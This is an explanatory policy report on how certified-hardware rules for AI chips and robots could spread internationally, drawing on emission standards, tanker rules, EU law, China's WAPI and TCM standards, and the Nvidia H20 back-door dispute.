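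Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, Infobae reports. A smuggled chip could then be cut off if its licence was no longer valid, whereas the Chip Security Act would at most reveal the chip's location. Such a chip would resemble certified hardware, but it would check for permission to operate, not for proof that a particular program was safe. Congress could impose the requirement on American companies' chips wherever they were sold, without asking other countries to join. But chips already abroad might not support the check, and foreign designers could sell chips without it.

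## When a large market's product rules spread to other countries

A licence requirement built into American chips would work abroad only as long as foreign customers needed those chips. Countries that buy a lot of hardware can instead impose a market-access condition, which lets companies sell a product there only if it meets the local standard, wherever they make it. If manufacturers then find it cheaper to build everything to that standard, customers in countries that never adopted the rule will get compliant products too, so checkers could spread without a treaty.

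### The California and Brussels effects

The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the spread of strict rules from a large market to its trading partners. His main example was California's limits on car exhaust. Californians accounted for about one-eighth of US consumer spending in 2020, according to Arizona Public Radio (2022), so few manufacturers can ignore them. Vogel said in the same programme that companies unwilling to make separate products for California and the rest of the country might as well make them all to California's standards.

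In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford applies the idea to the European Union. She argues that the EU can set rules for much of world trade through its market, without treaties or threats. She divides this Brussels effect into two parts. In the de facto effect, companies follow the EU's rule worldwide even though other countries' laws stay the same. In the de jure effect, other governments also adopt the rule, often because companies that have already paid to comply want their local competitors to bear the same cost.

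Bradford's clearest case of the de facto effect is chemicals. Bradford (2014) reports in *Exporting Standards* that Dow Chemical decided to make all its products comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold them. The cosmetics companies Revlon and L'Oréal reformulated all their products, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 per cent of its production. In electronics, Apple similarly put the USB-C charging socket that the EU was about to require into its new iPhones worldwide in 2023. The EU's limits on lead, mercury and other hazardous substances in electronics, in force from 2006, also had a de jure effect, since China and South Korea soon introduced similar limits.

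### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a rule spreads like this only when five conditions hold. One is that the market must be large, in the sense that it accounts for a large part of the exporter's sales. An EU directive on recycling cars and removing toxic metals from them hardly affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it affected Japanese and Korean ones. A European rule on certified robots would similarly have the most influence on manufacturers with many European customers, while a drone maker that sells mainly to its own country's army could ignore it.

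The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write a workable standard and keep non-compliant products out. This would be hard for certified hardware. Customs services under CoCom could not tell a nine-axis milling machine from a two-axis one, and telling a working checker from one that does not work is even harder.

The third condition is a preference for strict rules. If several countries regulate the same product, a company that wants a single version has to satisfy the strictest of them. Bradford adds that if each country is strict about a different feature, the product may end up safer than any one government required. This condition seems easy to meet when other countries have no rule about checkers, because a robot with a checker would be legal there. It would be harder to meet if two large markets each required their own approved checker, with their own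 signing keys. Unless a device could contain both, its maker would have to produce two versions.

Fourth, the people or activities the rule governs must be unable to move elsewhere. Consumers rarely emigrate to escape a product standard, but investors can move their money and shipowners can register their ships under another flag. A hospital has to use a surgical robot where its patients are, but an AI developer can train a model in another country, as Chinese companies did on rented chips in Malaysia. This condition therefore fails for much of the computing done on AI chips.

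Finally, making separate versions for different markets must be impractical or too expensive, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. The obstacle may be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended everywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle may also be practical. American farmers who grow genetically modified crops for some customers and ordinary ones for others must keep separate fields, equipment and storage, so some grow only varieties that the EU has approved. By contrast, film distributors could easily make separate DVDs for different markets by using region codes.

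### One version or two

A simple calculation shows when a manufacturer would put checkers in everything it sells. Suppose it already makes a certified device for participating states and sells N devices a year elsewhere. Let c be the cost of adding a checker to each of those devices, v the amount by which a checker lowers the price that outside customers will pay, and F the yearly cost of keeping a second version in production. The manufacturer will sell one version worldwide if:

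(c + v) × N < F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells 2,000 DNA synthesisers a year outside the regime and pays $500 for each checker. Its customers hardly notice the difference, so v is zero, and certifying these machines costs $1 million a year. If making a second, uncertified version would cost $3 million a year, the company makes only the certified one. Now suppose a chip company sells 200,000 chips a year outside the regime. Each checker costs $100, but customers who want to run forbidden programs, or who distrust the checker, offer $1,000 less per chip. Certifying all these chips would cost $220 million a year, so the company would keep an unrestricted version unless doing so cost more than that.

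For some products v could be negative, because customers may take compliance with a strict rule as a sign of quality. This is plausible for a medical robot but less likely for AI chips, since the checker is meant to stop the owner from doing certain things.

Nvidia's chips for China show that dividing this market is practical. After the first American export restrictions, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. When the United States restricted those too, Nvidia made the H20 for China. Each time, Nvidia found it worthwhile to adapt a chip to the rules for one country, and customers elsewhere could still buy the faster models.

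Nvidia was removing an ability from the chips it sold to outsiders. Under a certified-hardware regime it would instead be removing a restriction, which could be even easier. If the guarantee processor is a separate chip, the factory can leave it out, and if it is on the same chip, the factory might supply it permanently switched off. A market-access condition would not prevent this, because the unrestricted chips would never enter the territory. A state with its own chip companies would have to regulate what they make and export as well as what its residents buy.

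### The spread of car emission standards

Car emission limits provide the best measurements of how far a product standard can spread. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 per cent cut in exhaust emissions from new cars, although the government postponed the full limits until 1983. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) counts the countries that had adopted limits at least as strict as the first comprehensive American, Japanese or European ones. The total rose from two in 1976 to 46 in 2000 and 67 in 2009, and 36 of those 67 were developing countries. No treaty required countries to adopt the limits, but after more than 30 years only about a third of the world's countries had done so.

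Exports seem to explain much of the pattern. Japan, which sold many cars in the United States, had equivalent rules in force by 1978, before the Americans did. Germany and the United Kingdom, then Europe's two large car exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the American standards. France exported few cars to the United States and vetoed the proposal, so Europe adopted milder limits.

Saikawa tested this explanation on data from 129 countries between 1980 and 2000. A country was more likely to adopt standards if more of its car exports went to countries that already had them. In her main estimate, the odds of adopting standards in a given year were about six times as high for a country that sent all its car exports to such markets as for one that sent none, other things being equal. The margin of error is wide, from about 1.5 to 24 times. Countries also responded to competitors, adopting standards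 sooner if they did not dominate their export markets. Neither foreign aid nor a country's own carbon dioxide emissions, which she used as a stand-in for vehicle pollution, had a clear effect.

Saikawa's trade figures show how strong the pressure was. When only the importing country had standards, car exports were about half what they would have been if neither country had them. When both had them, exports were more than twice as high. Other differences between countries with and without standards may explain part of this, although Saikawa controls for many of them, including income, distance and trade agreements. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* also finds evidence that developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets tend to raise their own standards.

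China's adoption of European car emission standards shows how domestic companies can help spread a foreign market's rules. Until the early 1990s, Chinese carmakers sold almost entirely at home. As they began to look for customers abroad, companies that already had cleaner technology lobbied the government for European standards, according to Saikawa's interviews. The government introduced the standards in 2000, despite strong opposition from other domestic firms, because it wanted cleaner air and a more advanced car industry. A government in a similar position might adopt a certified-robot standard to help its exporters, even if it cared little about the risk from robots.

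Other evidence suggests that the effect is narrow. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at spending on pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had "at best a minor role" in changes elsewhere. That spending includes cleaning up factories, and although California can refuse cars that pollute, it can't refuse clean cars because the factory that made them pollutes. Bradford also points out that carmakers use different technologies for different regional emission limits, so even in this successful case they did not put the strictest technology into every car. Governments had to pass their own laws, and cars sold in countries without them could remain dirty.

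### Equipment rules for oil tankers

Oil tankers are the closest precedent for a hardware mandate, because governments tried both to limit what crews did and to require equipment that made pollution unnecessary. In *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, Mitchell (1995) describes how tankers, after delivering their cargo, used to fill some tanks with seawater for stability and wash out others. The water mixed with leftover oil, and the captain pumped it into the sea before the next port. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, stuck to the tanks. Tankers discharged a million tonnes or more each year, twice as much as accidents released.

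The MARPOL treaty has both discharge limits and equipment rules for oil that tankers release at sea. On each return voyage, a tanker may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, this is less than 7 tons instead of 400. The treaty also limits how much a tanker may release per mile and near coasts. The equipment rules cover segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, and crude oil washing, which cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

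| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner must do | Control discharges on every voyage | Fit the equipment once |
| Where inspectors can detect a violation | At sea, or in the port where the tanker next loads oil | In any port, or while the ship is under construction |
| Who can act | The state where the ship is registered, or in some cases the state that detects the violation | The state that detects it, which can also detain the ship |
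| Cost to the owner | Careful operation could save $17,000 a voyage in oil | Segregated tanks added $5 million to a new tanker and $1,500 to each voyage |

Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found that the equipment rules produced "dramatically higher levels of compliance" than the discharge limits, even though the discharge limits were cheaper for owners to obey and had the industry's support. Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same years, so differences in national wealth or politics cannot explain the result. Mitchell attributes it to the design of the rules.

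The table suggests why. A captain could break a discharge limit on any voyage, usually with nobody watching, and a patrol that found an oil slick still had to connect it to a ship. An owner who wanted to avoid the equipment rules had to order an illegal ship from a builder and bring it into ports where an inspector could see what was missing. Detention was also a serious threat, because a ship held in port earns nothing. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) describes a system that worked by preventing most violations, so governments had less need to catch and punish offenders.

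This is encouraging for certified hardware, which would also replace a rule about behaviour with a rule about equipment. But a separate ballast tank removes the reason to pollute, because its water contains no oil to get rid of, while a checker leaves the owner's reason for breaking the rule in place. A checker is also much easier to disable unnoticed than a ballast tank is to convert, as the Kongsberg case suggests.

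### How port states applied the tanker rules to outsiders

The equipment rules came largely from the United States, a powerful importer. In *Intentional Oil Pollution*, Mitchell (1993) contrasts the United Kingdom, which led the earlier and weaker efforts, with the United States, which wanted much stricter rules and had more power to get them. The United States first proposed double hulls, which add a second layer of steel around the cargo. Other shipping states accepted segregated tanks largely to avoid this more expensive requirement. The United States put the equipment rules into its own law in 1978, and in *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981), the U.S. Coast Guard told inspectors how to enforce that law alongside the new international standards.

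After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a US law of 1990 required double hulls on new tankers using American ports and set dates after which older single-hulled tankers could no longer use them. In 1992 MARPOL's members agreed on similar rules for the world fleet. The United States was too important a destination for most tanker owners to give up, and a ship has to meet the rules of every port it uses, whereas DVDs can be sold in different regional versions. The change was slow, and a National Academies study projected the international rule's effect on existing tankers as far ahead as 2015.

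MARPOL's members must also apply its rules to ships from countries that have not joined, as far as necessary to ensure that those ships are treated no more favourably than members' ships. An owner therefore gains little by registering a tanker in a non-member country if the ship will still visit members' ports. Inspectors first check the ship's pollution-prevention certificate, record of construction and equipment, and oil record book, according to RISK4SEA's *PSC Guidelines for MARPOL Annex I*. A hardware treaty could apply the same principle to drones and robots that cross a border.

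Port inspections have no effect on ships that avoid the inspecting ports. The OECD observed in the 1990s that shipowners could avoid international rules because flag states, ports, insurers and the societies that certify ships were not equally diligent. The shadow fleet, made up of hundreds of mostly old tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil in defiance of Western sanctions, now exploits these differences on a large scale. Many of the tankers have hidden owners, doubtful insurance or false registrations, and they can deliver to buyers whose ports carry out few checks. Sanctions gave the owners a reason to leave the supervised market altogether, which also put their ships beyond the reach of its safety inspectors.

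Even so, most of these tankers probably have double hulls, since shipyards have built few large tankers without them since the 1990s. A double hull is part of the ship's structure, so it stays in place when the ship is sold to a less careful owner. Certified devices sold second-hand to non-participating states would likewise keep some of their safety value, as long as the new owners could not or did not want to disable the checker.

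### Limits under World Trade Organization rules

A product standard that keeps out foreign goods can lead to a trade dispute. Saikawa notes that car emission standards fall under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The agreement lets governments set mandatory standards for legitimate purposes such as safety, the environment and national security. Governments must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic goods, and they may not restrict trade more than the purpose requires. They should normally base their standards on international ones where suitable ones exist.

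A rule requiring a checker in every drone, domestic or imported, would have a good chance of meeting these conditions, but foreign manufacturers could still object to its details. They might complain of discrimination if only laboratories in participating states could approve checkers. They might also argue that a signed certificate would give the same protection as a full mathematical proof while restricting trade less. An international standard for checkers, agreed before the rule took effect, would weaken both complaints.

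Governments can also rely on the security exception in the WTO's main agreement on goods. It permits measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as trade in military supplies or an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could examine whether such circumstances existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its steel tariffs, and the United States refused to accept the ruling. The exception would justify a ban on uncertified military drones much more easily than a ban on a friendly country's factory robots. It is also the more likely argument for excluding named foreign devices, whatever checkers they contain.

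### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software, is the closest thing to a certified-hardware rule in a large market. It covers products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. That includes most robots, drones and laboratory machines with a network connection. Manufacturers must design them securely and deal with flaws discovered after sale. The law does not require a device to check a proof before it acts.

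The act became law in December 2024 but takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. In July 2026, the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance, which is not binding but will probably be followed by national authorities (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

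It is too early to know whether manufacturers will apply the act's design rules worldwide, because they are not yet in force. Some benefits, such as software fixes, should spread easily, since a company that has written a fix for European customers can send it to customers elsewhere at very little cost. Extra security hardware would add to the cost of every device, so companies have more reason to leave it out of devices sold outside Europe.

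According to Addleshaw Goddard, the act also generally exempts products put on the market before 11 December 2027 from everything except the reporting duties, unless somebody substantially modifies them later. If a hardware mandate had the same exemption, manufacturers might hurry to sell uncertified machines before the deadline.

### Forecasts for the EU's AI Act

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung used Bradford's conditions to forecast how far the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, would spread. They expected both a de facto and a de jure effect for parts of it. The act's main requirements concern "high-risk" systems, which they estimated made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. They thought companies would probably offer the European version abroad for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but less often for credit scoring,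 where markets are more regional.

Their reasoning depends mainly on when a developer has to separate the compliant version of a product from the non-compliant one. If compliance requires a basic change early in development, selling both versions means maintaining two systems in parallel, so the company may prefer to sell the compliant one everywhere. If the change comes at the end, a second version costs little. They thought China unlikely to gain the same influence over products elsewhere, partly because companies often make separate products for the Chinese market already. A checker added to a finished chip would be a late change, and so easier to leave out of some versions than a checker that the rest of the design depended on.

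The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and, as Siegmann and Anderljung had thought possible, added duties for general-purpose models. The high-risk requirements will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can test their main forecast yet. Siegmann and Anderljung also doubted that another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, would change products abroad much. Apple's response in 2024 supports that doubt, because it cited the law when it delayed new AI features for European iPhone users but released them in the United States. A company can respond to a strict market by offering less there, which does not make its products safer in other countries.

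Withdrawing a feature is easier for software than for a robot or a synthesiser, but market-access rules are limited in the same way for all three because they govern only what companies sell into a territory. A foreign robot maker with many European customers might fit checkers to everything it builds. But a government that orders AI chips from its own factories for its own data centres does not need European customers, and refusing to buy its chips would not stop it from using them.

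## China's own trusted-computing standards

A government may also refuse foreign hardware because it distrusts whoever designed the checker. China has raised this objection to American technology for more than twenty years and has developed its own security chips and ciphers. Any regime asking China to accept a checker designed elsewhere would have to address the same objection.

### What a security chip does

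The nearest thing to a built-in checker in ordinary computers is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or a protected part of a larger one. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, describes it as hardware that creates and stores cryptographic keys and attests to the integrity of the computer around it. The attestation has three steps:

1. As the computer starts, each program calculates a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short number that changes if anybody alters the program.
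2. The TPM combines each new hash with a running value: new value = hash(old value, program's hash). The final value therefore depends on every program and on their order. Software can add to the value but cannot set it to a number of its choice.
3. When another computer asks for a report, the TPM replies as in the device identity check described earlier, but signs the running value together with the random number.

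The other computer then compares the running value with the one it expects. If somebody has replaced the operating system, the values differ. The TPM can also withhold a stored key, such as the one that unlocks the disk, unless the value is right. But it cannot judge whether a program is safe, and it does not stop an altered program from running. A proof-checking device would have to do both.

The signed report is reliable only if only the chip has the private key and the chip has no hidden functions. A dishonest designer could keep copies of the keys and forge reports, or build in a random-number generator whose output the designer can predict. The designer could also add a secret command that turns the chip off, and the chip would behave normally in every test until somebody sent that command.

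Some of these fears are long-standing. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, the DES cipher and the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Asecuritysite's *How Do The Chinese Ciphers Compare with NIST Standards?* (2023) mentions a similar suspicion when it presents China's ciphers as an alternative for Chinese companies.

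### The WAPI dispute

China's first large attempt to replace a foreign security standard was in wireless networking. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, traces it to 2001, when the Ministry of Information Industry set up a group of research institutes and companies to write Chinese standards. Wi-Fi's original encryption was easy to break because it used weak 40-bit keys and everybody on a network shared the same one. By the end of 2002 the group had produced a replacement called WAPI.

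In November 2003 the Chinese government announced that from 1 December all wireless network equipment made, imported or sold in China would have to comply with WAPI. It then gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004 to comply. WAPI's encryption method was a state secret, which the government disclosed only to selected Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Gao counts 11 such companies, while Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, counts two dozen. A foreign manufacturer would have to make a deal with one of these companies, many of which were its competitors.

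Foreign companies feared that they would have to reveal their chip designs and pay whatever their Chinese partners demanded. The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade body, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers to urge China to drop the plan, according to IEEE Spectrum. In April Intel said it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI.

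China had few alternatives of its own. Of the Chinese computer makers that applied for certification, only Founder had received it, and officials told Gao that Founder's wireless access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi and cost too much to make. On 21 April 2004, China agreed to suspend the WAPI mandate indefinitely and revise the standard in response to comments. In return, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports to China.

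China then tried to make WAPI an international standard, in competition with 802.11i, an improved Wi-Fi security standard from the US-based engineering body IEEE. Three of the five Chinese experts could not get US visas for a meeting in Florida in November 2004. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda and the Chinese delegation walked out. China Daily (2005) reported the delegation's complaint that "international monopoly forces" had blocked WAPI.

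In the final vote in March 2006, eight of 30 countries supported WAPI and 24 of 31 supported 802.11i. Some who rejected WAPI said that its developers had worked in private and had not disclosed all the underlying technology, so nobody could be sure that it lacked a back door. China had the same worry about foreign standards. It appealed, accusing IEEE of conspiracy and intimidation, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) promised to investigate (Redmond Channel Partner, *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle*, 2006), but the result stood.

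Wi-Fi's weaknesses gave China a good reason to want better encryption, although Cromer thinks it unclear whether its own standard, WAPI, was more secure. Those weaknesses do not explain why China let only selected Chinese companies have the encryption method. That restriction helped Chinese industry, though China later signalled that it would license foreign companies too. WAPI survived in the smaller market of government purchasing. In December 2005 three Chinese ministries told government bodies to give priority to Chinese wireless technology. China argued that this was allowed because it had made no commitments on government purchasing at the World Trade Organization.

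### The Trusted Cryptography Module

China's equivalent of the TPM is the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). According to the text of a 2012 Chinese standard published by Code of China, a trusted computer needs a "root of trust" for each of three jobs: measuring software, storing keys and reporting the results. A TPM-based computer does the same three jobs. The main difference is that the TCM uses Chinese cryptography:

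| Task | Chinese algorithm | Common international equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Signing messages and agreeing on keys | SM2 | ECDSA and related methods |
| Calculating hashes | SM3 | SHA-256 |
| Encrypting data | SM4 | AES |

China's cryptography regulator, OSCCA, announced SM2 in December 2010, according to O'Reilly's *SM2 Public-Key Encryption Algorithm*. China published the cipher used in WAPI, later named SM4, in January 2006, too late to change WAPI's reputation for secrecy. Foreign cryptographers can check published ciphers for weaknesses, so SM2 and SM4 are easier to trust abroad than WAPI was.

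The law protected the Chinese chips from competition. The ICMC conference presentation *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015) explains that companies could sell or use a product whose core function was encryption, such as a TPM chip, only if OSCCA had certified it, and that no foreign encryption product was lawful in China. The rule did not affect software. It was also easier for foreign computer makers to comply with than the WAPI mandate, because they could fit a different security chip or none. A cryptography law that took effect in 2020 made certification voluntary for most commercial products.

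Meanwhile, the TPM standard became more flexible. TPM 1.2 relied on a single hash function, SHA-1, which researchers learned to attack in 2005. TPM 2.0, which became an international standard in 2015, has "algorithm agility", meaning that manufacturers can add new cryptographic algorithms, as Trusted Computing Group's *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* explains. By 2021, many of the group's specifications included the Chinese hash function SM3, according to a message that Zhang (2021) quotes in *tpm*, a discussion among Linux developers. A manufacturer can therefore build a TPM that supports both Chinese and American ciphers.

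This solved the easier part of the problem. A country can choose ciphers it trusts and still not know whether the factory kept copies of the keys or added a hidden command.

### The H20 back-door dispute

The same suspicion extended to AI chips in July 2025, just after the United States let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain back doors that let manufacturers control them remotely. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems in sensitive posts.

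Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes an English version of its statement. The regulator gave no technical evidence of a back door. It pointed out that American lawmakers wanted location tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The official news agency Xinhua said the aim was to protect Chinese users' networks and data, in a report carried by China Daily as *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). A member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry called the summons normal international practice, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

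A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to a formal security review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products. Many other Chinese companies became wary of Micron.

Nvidia told reporters that its chips had no back doors for remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* went further and argued that no chip should have a built-in kill switch, because hackers could use it too. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA design that encrypted messages but let the US government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its open back door put users off.

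The denial did not satisfy Chinese state media. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster claimed that a hardware back door could shut Nvidia's chips down remotely, and the *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Outsiders could not settle the matter, because tests might never trigger a hidden command and Nvidia does not publish its full designs.

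A company selling flexHEG chips would be in a weaker position than Nvidia. It could not deny that the chips had a shutdown mechanism, because some versions would be designed to stop working if the owner failed to install updates. It would have to show who controlled the mechanism and that nobody could use it in any other way.

### What China bought afterwards

China restricted several Nvidia products over the following year, but never shut the company out completely:

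- **August 2025:** officials discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).
- **January 2026:** after the United States approved sales of the more powerful H200, China limited purchases to special circumstances such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) quotes a source who called this "basically a ban for now".
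- **May 2026:** Chinese customs banned the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that AI developers had also been buying, according to a *Financial Times* report described in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*.
- **August 2026:** ByteDance and the internet company Tencent received the first H200s under case-by-case import licences. Each had American permission for up to about 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports.

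Even buyers with military ties continued to use Nvidia chips. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for about $123,000. It also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power from Chinese companies that had H200s and other Nvidia chips. The Straits Times describes the procurement records for these deals in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*.

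### Security concern or industrial policy

China's security concern had some basis. Five days after the summons, a senior American official confirmed that the US government was discussing software or physical changes to make chips easier to track, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The advice against the H20 was strictest where a back door would do the most damage. A foreign chip can also be a security risk without a back door. The United States had stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, so Chinese companies knew their supply depended on US government decisions.

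Other evidence points to industrial policy. The July statement concerned the H20, but the later restrictions covered the H200 and even a gaming card. Before limiting H200 purchases, the authorities reportedly considered making developers buy a share of their chips from Chinese manufacturers, which would support those companies but leave any back door in the remaining Nvidia chips. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia* reports that President Trump said China had chosen not to approve the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips. He had reason to prefer an explanation that did not blame American plans to track chips, but a technology researcher at a university in China also says, in Pak's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that the country's current five-year plan emphasises homegrown innovation. BGR mentions bargaining over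 trade as another possible motive.

The university's purchases show that one sensitive institution accepted the risk. They are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the two H200s were for its management school and Chinese developers still tend to prefer Nvidia's chips to the alternatives.

The security and industrial motives probably both mattered, since a Chinese chip industry would reduce dependence on the United States and earn money. One way to learn which matters more would be to offer China an advanced chip whose design its engineers could inspect and whose production they could watch. If China still refused, industrial policy would be the more likely reason. Nobody has publicly made such an offer.

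### Designs that rivals could both trust

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to produce a flexHEG that rival states could trust. The cheapest is to adapt an existing design. Commercial security chips are poor candidates, because their makers work in a hurry, expect less capable attackers and often tie the security functions to their own proprietary systems. Anyone can examine the designs of open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip, and seL4, a small operating-system core, and foreign experts could ask the designers to justify each choice. But a very suspicious state might still fear that it had missed something.

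The second way is for rival states to design the system together from the start, so that no side can add a feature without explaining it to the others. Aarne and Petrie think this may be especially important for the tamper-proof enclosure. Reviewers can check a processor's logic mathematically, but they have no equally good method for physical defences.

Neither approach shows that a factory followed the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that representatives of each major bloc watch production, and that the factory send chips to randomly chosen testing sites. Customers would also receive randomly assigned devices, so that someone who had tampered with a batch could not arrange to buy it.

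States that cannot cooperate closely enough to share a design have a third option, which is duplication. Each bloc designs and makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and everything passes through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks. A back door that makes one processor approve a forbidden computation is therefore useless, because the other processor will not approve it. The part that compares the outputs needs protection that both blocs trust, perhaps one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they did not expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie think it would be acceptable if the cost of the security parts rose from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

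Duplication protects much less well against remote shutdown, which was China's complaint about the H20. Either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that each processor has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden way to approve forbidden work, and a separate 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden way to stop the device. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both processors can approve forbidden work is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one can stop the device is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. The flaws might not be independent, since an error in the shared specification would affect both processors.

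Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each a reason to make them hard to break. But they reject having each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because the bloc that made them might use hidden flaws to restrict its rival's chips.

### Recognising two standards

Under mutual recognition, the two blocs would each keep their own standard for checkers and accept devices certified to the other's. They could use different ciphers, since a device can support both sets, as TPM 2.0 allows. But they would have to agree on the safety rules and on how to withdraw approval from a faulty checker. Otherwise, buyers who wanted to avoid a strict rule would choose devices certified to the more lenient standard.

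Mathematical proofs would be easier to recognise across borders than signed certificates. A certificate is useful only to recipients who trust the organisation that signed it, whereas they can check a proof themselves. If both blocs used the same format for rules and proofs, a Chinese-designed checker could verify an American company's proof without relying on any American institution. The recipient would still need to know that the proof applied to the program actually running.

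Mutual recognition would work best for machines such as factory robots and medical devices, where the buyer's country usually wants the checker to work and can test samples before accepting the other standard. It would be much riskier for AI chips under an agreement between rivals such as China and the United States. Each country would have to believe that the other's checkers also restricted the other government's own data centres, and would probably insist on inspecting the other's production or having its own processor inside the device.

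Mutual recognition has one advantage over a single foreign standard for a government that wants to build up its own industry. Domestic companies could continue to make the checkers. WAPI offered foreign companies no such role, which made it far less attractive to them.

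## How much hardware non-adopting countries can supply

If China stayed outside a certified-hardware regime and relied on its own chips, the world's supply of new uncertified computing power would depend mainly on how many chips China could make. Smuggled and rented chips add to China's supply today, but most are American designs. If the United States joined the regime, new versions of those designs would contain a checker, but chips designed and made in China would not.

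### China's output of AI chips

Huawei makes China's most powerful AI chips, the Ascend series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives Huawei's own sales forecast, based on orders, and a reported production target for its main chip, the 950PR. Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* describes shipment data from the market-research company IDC. Epoch AI independently estimated Huawei's output from how many chips its memory supply could support.

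| Measure | Figure for 2026 | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI-chip revenue | About $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion | Company forecast |
| Production of the 950PR | About 750,000 | Press reports of a target |
| Huawei's shipments in China, January to June | 572,000, up from over 300,000 | Market research |
| Huawei's total production | 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s | Independent estimate |

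Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in the number of chips it sells in China than in the total computing power it produces. IDC gives Nvidia 34 per cent of Chinese shipments in the first half of 2026, Huawei 28 per cent and the next four Chinese makers 19 per cent together. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips worldwide this year, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output has less than 4 per cent of that computing power, because it makes a quarter as many chips and each is about a seventh as powerful.

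Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this spring that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's 34 per cent. IDC does not say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include smuggled ones. Huang has argued that American export controls are handing the market to Huawei, and a share of zero would support that argument.

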